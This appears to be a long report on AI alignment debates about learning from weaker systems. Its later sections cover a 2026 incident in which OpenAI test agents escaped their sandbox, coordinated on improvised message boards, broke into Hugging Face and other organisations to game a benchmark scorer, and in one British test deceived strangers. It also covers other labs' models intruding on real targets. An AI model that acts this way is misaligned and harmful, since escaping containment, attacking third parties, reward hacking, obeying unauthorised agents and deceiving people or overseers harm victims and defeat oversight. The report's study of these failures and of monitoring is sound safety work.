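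Kokotajlo compared the problem to a space capsule whose software has a variable set to 1 in every test and to 0 whenever live astronauts are aboard, with other parts of the program behaving differently depending on its value. If nobody could read the code, no number of successful tests would show what the capsule would do with a crew. A crash-test dummy can stand in for a person in an ordinary rocket because the rocket doesn't have this defect, but a model that can tell a test from real use does.

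Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of the ways he expects alignment to fail, gives another reason for expecting earlier lessons to fall short. He expects alignment to have simple, robust solutions, but he thinks developers will face the critical try before they have found them. He compares this to the history of neural networks. Most early networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid, and researchers took decades to discover and adopt ReLU, a much simpler function that outputs the larger of its input and zero and works far better.

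Yudkowsky uses the Chernobyl reactor as an example of a project that nearly worked. Reactors of its type had run for years, and the Soviet engineers had a written theory of why the reactors shouldn't explode. He thinks those engineers understood their machine far better than anyone understands what happens inside a large AI model. He concludes that competent engineers succeed at unforgiving projects mainly by refusing the ones they don't understand. In his view, an aerospace engineer would refuse to design a contagious virus that reverses ageing, and AI companies should likewise refuse to build superintelligence.

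According to a commenter, at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how Chernobyl's type of reactor could explode in the circumstances in which it later did. Officials judged the repair too expensive for the risk and added a prohibition to the manual instead. To obey it, operators needed a number that the control room didn't display and that a computer in a separate building had to calculate. By this account, the Soviet nuclear industry had learned enough about the physics in time but didn't fix the reactor.

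### What weaker systems can teach

This is close to the position Paul Christiano took in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to the list. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can build small models that fail in the ways they fear and study them. They can also work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and measure their progress against standards they can't yet meet.

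Christiano also expects AI to improve without a sudden leap. Developers train models continuously as they become more capable, so they don't have to apply lessons from a weak system directly to an overwhelmingly powerful one. Before any system could overpower humanity, he argues, others nearly as capable would already have done damage in cruder ways or greatly advanced human research, including research on alignment. Yudkowsky had argued that a deceptive system will hide many problems. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve deception, they lose regardless of the other problems, but if they succeed, they can then see and study the rest.

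Christiano is still worried. In most industries, failures force companies to fix their products, but he thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing will make them solve it until it is too late. He says this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. His coin-flip estimate for the fastest route is consistent with that. He thinks people could learn what they need but doubts they will take the time.

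His reply depends on there being time. An unnamed commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano had recently put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40%. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky's framing plays down what people can learn from non-critical attempts. He said AI systems may start to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give developers some chances to practise. He made the case again in a 2026 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, writing that each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe and that work with weaker systems can lower it substantially. He said the reduction depends on how long developers have those systems, how well they use the time, and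 how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He also said Yudkowsky hadn't engaged with the best reasons for expecting such work to help.

Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complicated project that people got right the first time. NASA prepared for it in less dangerous settings that were similar enough for the lessons to apply to the real mission. He thinks the real worry about AI is that developers can't do the same, for instance because the system resists their efforts to examine it. He treats this as a separate claim that doesn't follow from having only one attempt.

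### Making the try less critical

Carlsmith also asks whether people could build very capable AI without ever facing such an attempt. He thinks they should aim for a world in which no single system could take over even if it tried, which would mean spreading power widely and keeping defences strong. This might not be enough, because the best defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligence, and people would then depend on the defenders not joining the attacker. Separate systems could also overwhelm people without coordinating, if enough of them grabbed power in the same short period, such as during a war. Carlsmith suggests restricting how AI systems communicate, which would make coordination harder but do little to prevent uncoordinated grabs.

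Yudkowsky does not trust AI systems to police one another, because he expects superintelligences to strike a bargain that suits all of them and leaves people out. He adds that relying on such policing would itself be a single try, since nobody could repair the arrangement after it failed. Kokotajlo is somewhat more hopeful. He argues that very realistic tests could make a critical try less novel, provided the model can't tell that they are tests. He also argues that monitoring, layers of redundancy and rewarding AI systems for cooperating could make it less critical.

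Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI would build the next and a misaligned one could pass on its goals. He guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through one critical try if their only other handicap were ordinary over-optimism. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of failure would be 56%. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies race as they now plan to, but his overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might agree on rules. He says he has no good quantitative method for these figures.

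Some readers asked whether an AI system attempting a takeover would also have only one try. If people caught it, they would learn a great deal and be on their guard. But a system whose first attempt failed without anyone noticing could try again. One commenter also worried that a series of clumsy attempts would convince the public that AI takeovers are nothing to fear, while later systems learned from the mistakes.

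### A race between drift and correction

One commenter thought the dispute over having only one try obscured a familiar problem in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. An autopilot works as long as it corrects errors faster than they grow, and people lose control of a system when it drifts off course faster than they can bring it back. When Viking lost its antenna, NASA could no longer correct the spacecraft. On the Mars Observer, the vapours built up for eleven months without any sensor showing a problem. The French generals misjudged both speeds, expecting the Germans to advance more slowly and their own troops to arrive sooner than they did.

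With superintelligence, the commenter wrote, the drift could outpace human reactions, and the system might hide it or interfere with the people trying to correct it. Classical control theory deals with disturbances such as gusts of wind, which don't plan, so its methods can't simply be applied to superintelligence. Still, comparing the speed of drift with the speed of correction is more useful to an institution than arguing about what counts as one try. A regulator can speed up correction by getting reports sooner or by already having the power to order a halt, and a lab can slow the drift by training more capable models less often.

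Another reader asked whether people might respond in the middle of a disaster. The Maginot Line took years to build and the Germans crossed the Ardennes in days, but an AI crisis might last long enough for governments to stop the training of new models. The speed of the crisis relative to the response matters more than how gradual it is. For some dangers, though, people can't learn anything from small steps. A third commenter pointed out that testing a bomb a tenth of the size would not have settled the old worry that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Anyone who relies on gradual progress has to explain how each step makes the next one safer.

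### The case that society has time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have that time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. A lab may invent a better model quickly, but other companies have to build products with it, and organisations have to learn to use them. Electricity made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around it. Institutions are slowest to adopt technology where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis from the medical-software company Epic did well in the company's own tests, then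 missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

On this view, nobody will put an AI system in charge of something important until it has proved reliable at something less important. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it long before anyone gave it real power. They regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining the inside of a model and by using other AI systems to catch it. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help show whether it is.

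Yudkowsky's example of the ten-dollar loan is the obvious answer to the paperclip robot. A system that misunderstands instructions will fail small jobs, but one that behaves well because it is weak, or because it knows someone is watching, will pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this objection by doubting that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They expect AI to be little better than people using AI, and they predicted that it wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for keeping control relies on AI having only a small advantage over people who use it, so a failed prediction would weaken their case.

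Slow adoption also protects people only from systems that must be adopted before they can do harm. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers can do harm without waiting for adoption. They propose countering misuse with resilience, such as repairing the software of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They don't discuss runaway systems there, but the point about adoption seems to apply to them too, because a lab can use a new model for its own research long before any hospital buys it.

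Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the choice between these views affects policy. Making powerful AI widely available would help society adapt if they are right, but could release an uncontrollable system if they are wrong. Restricting it to a few closely watched companies might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave everyone else less prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two policies would work, though some measures, such as making companies more transparent, help whichever view is right.

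### How far the lessons carry over

Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith all accept that failure could be irreversible and that people can learn something from weaker systems. They disagree about how much of what people learn will still hold for a system that could cause such a failure. One commenter called this a quantitative disagreement and said nothing in Yudkowsky's essay could settle the quantity. That seems right, since the examples of space probes and forts show that careful preparation can fall short, but not how similar one generation of AI will be to the next.

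An example with made-up numbers shows why the quantity matters. Suppose companies build five generations of models, and the chance of a serious failure is 20% in the first generation and halves with each new one as developers learn. In one version of the example, 1% of serious failures are irreversible in every generation. In another, that share starts at 1% and doubles with each generation, because more capable systems do damage that is harder to undo. In the last, it starts at 1% and quadruples with each generation until it reaches 100%.

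| Generation | Chance of serious failure | Irreversible risk if the share stays at 1% | Irreversible risk if the share doubles | Irreversible risk if the share quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.025% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.0125% | 0.2% | 1.25% |
| All five | | about 0.4% | about 1.0% | about 4.2% |

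Each entry is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the share of such failures that are irreversible. The totals are very slightly lower than the sums of the entries, because a later generation adds risk only if no earlier one has ended in catastrophe.

Developers learn equally fast in all three versions, and their record of failures looks the same. By the fifth generation, serious failures are sixteen times rarer than at the start. But the total risk in the third version is about ten times that in the first, because the remaining failures are much worse. The risk from each new generation falls only when developers reduce the rate of failures faster than rising capability increases the share that are irreversible. A safety record that counts failures without noting which ones people could have recovered from would not show this difference in risk.

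Learning still matters a great deal in the worst version. If the chance of a serious failure had stayed at 20% throughout, the total risk would have been about 33% instead of 4.2%, which supports Marks and Christiano. But if developers learn as before for four generations, and the fifth is so different that their lessons don't apply and the chance of failure returns to 20%, the total is about 22%. This is the kind of case Yudkowsky fears. Most of the danger comes from the fifth generation, which developers had no reason to worry about based on the record.

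The calculation assumes only five generations. A commenter pointed out that if companies never stop building new systems, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from the nth generation has to fall faster than 1/n, or one eventually becomes nearly certain. Risks of 1%, a half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on fall too slowly, though reaching near certainty would take more generations than anyone could build. Marks expects only a limited number of dangerous rounds, after which people either suffer a catastrophe or hand over to AI systems that can manage the rest safely.

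The example also treats failures in different generations as independent, but every generation could share the same hidden flaw. It assumes, too, that developers notice each failure and learn from it. If models became better at hiding their failures, developers would see the failure rate halve with each generation while the true rate stayed much higher.

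## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A lab can learn from a failure only if somebody there notices it and acts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain their actions. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in, and a security alert and a crashed server were further warnings.

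The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. A model succeeds by retrieving hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model, which the company had trained to persist at hard problems and to cooperate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

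The sandbox had no direct internet connection. Agents could only request software packages from an internal server, which fetched them from outside, and the agents got out through that server.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and it left a file on the package server while attempting to get out through it. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, so the server became a message board that agents in separate runs could read. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal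 team saw an agent using the message board and agents on the internet without permission, but training continued.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gave themselves administrator rights on the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the server as an improvised message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

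Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. Responders found an administrator account that no person had created and treated the problem as a security fault. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, replaced the server with a rebuilt version and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. The rebuild also erased the message board, though that wasn't its purpose. Testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July the agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

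OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know the message board existed or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. The responders of 27 June had described the board correctly a week before the outage, but that knowledge did not reach the people deciding whether to restart.

The July responders repaired the software flaw, as security teams normally do. This closed one route but did not address the cause, the research model's tendency to look for such routes. The model had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet connection were available, and its agents looked for replacements as soon as testing resumed.

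### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts that the account owners had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the new board. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of one system to administrator-level access across several. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, taken production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

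The agents divided the work among themselves. Some looked for flaws, others looked for credentials, and a few coordinated. When one announced that it was preparing to copy out a dataset and told the rest to hold, others reasoned that they should wait for its signal. They also got in one another's way, and some refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and added, "We won't." Some took destructive steps to stop other agents from moving private data.

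Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose. Its staff had relied heavily on AI to find and analyse the attack. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), they first turned to frontier models, but safety filters blocked analysis of the malicious code. They then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own computers. The attacking agents were running without such filters.

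On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's own research network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of machines there, which set off an alert. Nobody at OpenAI connected the alert with the Hugging Face intrusion until the next day, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and the two companies compared their evidence. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July.

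OpenAI's announcement said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the attack on OpenAI's network. But the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week by then, and OpenAI found out about it because the agents went on to attack OpenAI too.

### Why the agents did it

When OpenAI announced the intrusion in July, it thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. By late August it had concluded that most of the agents already had the correct answers, or flags, because they had found the benchmark's code online and worked out how to produce them. The agents had also read that the benchmark's scorer checks whether a model reached the flag by the intended route, and they expected to fail that check. METR and Redwood Research, two outside nonprofits that examined the episode, said the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer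 worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't make the check, so the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

OpenAI names reward hacking as a main cause and found that training had encouraged it. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the exercise, reached the original, copied it and received a high reward. That reward made the model more likely to look for such weaknesses again. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on.

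The tasks made this worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators suspected that some were impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find the board and join in. OpenAI wanted the model to be persistent, but when a task has no legitimate solution, a persistent agent has only illegitimate ones left to try. A lab can't remove all its unsolved tasks, because it needs some that are too hard for a model to measure the model's upper limit, but it can give agents credit for stopping.

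Agents also adopted goals from one another. One considered running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as though someone in charge had approved. OpenAI trains its models to delegate to other agents and cooperate with them through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. OpenAI had not trained the models to check whether messages came from someone with the authority to send them.

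The last cause was OpenAI's decision to run its internal tests without the layers of protection its paying customers get, which include instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI found that the customer setup could cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a reason to switch off some of these protections, because a filter that blocks hacking makes it impossible to measure hacking. But that reason doesn't cover monitoring, since software that reads an agent's reasoning and raises an alarm doesn't interfere with the measurement. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests.

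These explanations are plausible, though OpenAI reached them by searching its records for behaviour similar to what it already knew about. It says only that rewarded cheating "may have contributed" to the attack. It did not retrain the model without the flawed exercises to see whether the behaviour disappeared. That experiment would be expensive and, with this model, somewhat dangerous.

### The response and its price

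On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had been using as message boards. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it found and shut down another version it had missed.

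OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. After the pause, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to check its safeguards. It paused partly because of the intrusion and partly because of early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to do enough damage by hacking to reach the most serious level in OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI might have slowed down for Astra alone, so the pause can't be credited wholly to learning from the intrusion.

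OpenAI now isolates its test environments more strictly and requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or testing. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to research probably cost OpenAI much more.

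The most important change may be the 30-minute rule. When a monitor flags that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a suspicious run could last about an hour. That would have been fast enough to stop the agents, which needed most of a day to spread through Hugging Face.

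The rule still depends on people answering the page and being willing to interrupt their colleagues' work. OpenAI is building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, and others that would halt every test of a given kind across the company. It is also writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it, which the on-call staff decided for themselves in June.

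OpenAI now gives models more reward in training for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also building exercises in which models must refuse instructions from agents with no authority over them. These measures address the causes more directly than a stronger sandbox does, but it will be hard to know how well they work until a model again faces an impossible task and has a way to escape its sandbox.

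### An alarm a day early

OpenAI reports that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that OpenAI already had the solution and only needed to switch it on.

The claim concerns the monitoring system as it stood in late August, after OpenAI had improved it. Investigators had by then spent weeks studying these agents, and OpenAI says it used that hindsight to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour that occurred. A detector adjusted to a known incident will usually detect it. To learn how well the monitor would detect the next incident, OpenAI would need to test it on behaviour that nobody had in mind when adjusting it.

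We also learn little from a count of catches without a count of false alarms. As an invented example, if a lab ran a million test attempts a week and its monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would get about six false alarms an hour, day and night, each with a 30-minute deadline. People in that position learn to dismiss alarms or raise the threshold for sending them, and either makes a real incident easier to miss.

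In OpenAI's favour, these agents were not hard to catch. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized." A monitor with no special preparation would probably have flagged reasoning like that.

But OpenAI mainly failed to act on what it had detected. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. About 46 days earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet, which they were forbidden to do, and responders had found the message board 14 days before the break-in. OpenAI let the work continue both times. An extra day's notice in July would have helped only if somebody had responded to it differently, so the 30-minute rule matters more than the better monitor.

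### What other labs found in their logs

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, before any of the events at OpenAI. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the time it published on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

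Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational mistake than to misalignment. It had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models reached the internet without breaking out of anything. In the most damaging case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company and got into a database.

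The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this in its reasoning and continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, broke in but stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by the apparent improvement from oldest to newest, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

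On 5 August Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation during a test. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes this to a setup mistake by Irregular, which was also Meta's testing partner. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes these cases from OpenAI's, where the agents had to find an unknown flaw to get out. A lab can find and close a connection left open by mistake if it checks before each test, but such checks can't catch an unknown flaw.

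The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off their developers' filters. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them directed at real people, according to the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) account of the institute's paper. None of the attacks appears to have succeeded. The government's experts had either not learned the lesson of 21 July or not applied it to tests already planned.

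Researchers at Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit, then showed that OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, from 11 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. The agents had been trying to collect public documents, many from British local councils, and used the site as a makeshift web browser. RubyGems had to close registration for four days without knowing who was responsible. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German wiki, which they treated as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident only after the researchers came forward. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible explanations for its silence and thought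 both were bad. Either the company still couldn't find the attack in its own records, or it had found it and not told the victims.

Later in September the Australian government announced that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine and worked around the portal's restrictions when they blocked it. OpenAI found the breach on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It said it had spent the month "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that month it published its full report on Hugging Face. The Australian authorities had not noticed the agent themselves, and the prime minister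 said the investigation would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

| Target | Lab | When agents acted | When the lab knew | When the public knew | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations | Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Three companies | Google | May | July | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
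| RubyGems | OpenAI | From 11 May | Unclear | 11 September | Nightingale Collective |
| Medicare statistics | OpenAI | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | Australian government |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | 10–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

Google's cases also came from a test that Irregular ran. Google had decided not to disclose them because its Gemini models stopped each intrusion when they found that the target was real, and it said the models had done no harm.

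The list makes it hard to accept the judgement in OpenAI's technical report that the Hugging Face attack was an outlier produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." The attack was unusual in its scale and sophistication, but agents had been getting onto the internet without permission, recruiting one another or bypassing restrictions to finish a task since at least May. They did so on several sites, in work as ordinary as filling in spreadsheets.

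### How well the labs learned

Aviation and nuclear power suggest four conditions for learning from mistakes, and only one of them, that people survive the failure, held without exception here. Hugging Face lost credentials and some data, rebuilt what it had to and kept operating. OpenAI found no effect on its customers.

Detection mostly failed. Hugging Face caught its intruder. Anthropic found its cases as soon as it looked, but it looked because of someone else's accident, three months after its first case. RubyGems saw the attack but couldn't identify the attacker. At OpenAI, a warning that some people understood never reached those who needed it, as happened after the Davis-Besse reactor incident.

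The condition that someone free to publish must investigate was partly met. OpenAI published a detailed account 37 days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, much faster than the year aviation rules allow for a final report. The account included embarrassing facts, such as the June decision to let the test run. But OpenAI was the company at fault, and it chose what to investigate and publish. Forlini notes that its report omits the instructions it gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the agents had strayed from them. Redwood Research and METR could publish independently, but their work mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July and left out both the missed warnings and OpenAI's response. Google chose to say nothing, which shows how much still depended on each lab's opinion of what the public should hear.

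The lessons from this case about test environments apply well to future cases. The labs build these environments in similar ways and several used the same contractor, Irregular, so correcting one mistake there could protect four companies at once. The lessons about the models apply less reliably. On 19 July a different research model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to make itself an administrator. Retraining the first model would not have prevented this. OpenAI has also warned that future incidents may not look like this one.

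### If the agents had tried to stay hidden

All of this concerns agents that were trying to get a good score and showed no interest in who was watching them. They tried to deceive the automated scorer by erasing or faking parts of the record of their actions, but OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers," and none of the tampering it saw reached the logs that its monitors read. The models also wrote openly about their deceptions in their reasoning.

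When the agents were caught, it was because they were careless. They crashed a server with their traffic, set off a standard alarm by scanning the internal network, and left stolen files in public places. At RubyGems, hundreds of their packages had "oai" in the name. Agents trying to avoid being stopped would have had reason to avoid all of this. On 19 July, the agents had some of what they would have needed to go further. They could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security-monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

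The British tests suggest that current agents can deceive people when a task seems to call for it. One agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. When a person warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to vouch for the code, posing as an unconnected reviewer, and planned the timing so that the two comments would look independent. The agent was deceiving strangers, not its overseers, apparently to finish an exercise. An agent that wanted to keep running could use the same methods on the staff member who is paged and has 30 minutes to decide whether the alarm is false.

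In that case the conditions for learning from an accident would fail together. People would have to notice it using sensors that the agents might control, and investigate it using records that the agents had a motive to alter. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would miss whatever the agents stopped writing down. The accident would also be less likely to remain survivable, because agents trying to avoid shutdown would not stop once they had a flag and would have a motive to spread to more systems.

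These agents would have found it difficult to coordinate concealment. They interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and some sabotaged others on principle. Hundreds of agents would have had to keep quiet, and any one of them could have exposed the rest. This offers some protection, though it weakens as developers train models to cooperate better. However, OpenAI got its first alert on 19 July and did not stop all use of the model until 25 July, even though the model was not resisting and ran on OpenAI's own computers. The company found the last stray version four days later.

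## What nonprofits can see and stop: METR, Redwood Research and the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI decided what to investigate and publish about the July intrusion, but it let outsiders from METR and Redwood Research examine part of the evidence. These nonprofits have no authority over any lab and can report only what a lab lets them see. The OpenAI Foundation, also a nonprofit, has the legal power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it can use that power well only if its directors hear about a danger in time.

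### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes the investigators' findings and the terms they worked under. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company admitted responsibility. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits.

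The agreement listed seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide anything. OpenAI added the one about whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The researchers agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week.

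The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. They could read what the model's agents had written, but they couldn't test how the model would act in a similar situation. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask its staff for data.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their written reasoning. That was too much to read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the logs and pick out passages for them to check. About 5% of the agents in the attack had themselves run on Sol. Sol produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators could check only parts of it. They caught Sol making mistakes and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agent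 whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time without AI, which is surely right, but the AI did not have to be Sol. Hugging Face had analysed the same attack with an open Chinese model on its own computers. If OpenAI had let the investigators run another developer's model on its premises, they would have had less reason to fear that the AI was covering for the agents. Instead, OpenAI gave them free use of Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth. They took no payment for the investigation.

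### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board between 8 and 13 July to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The public learned that number from outside investigators. OpenAI's own report did not give it, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), though the company confirmed it.

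Wijk and colleagues also found more organisation than OpenAI's first announcement had suggested. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the group learn about the scorer. During the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in quickly, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

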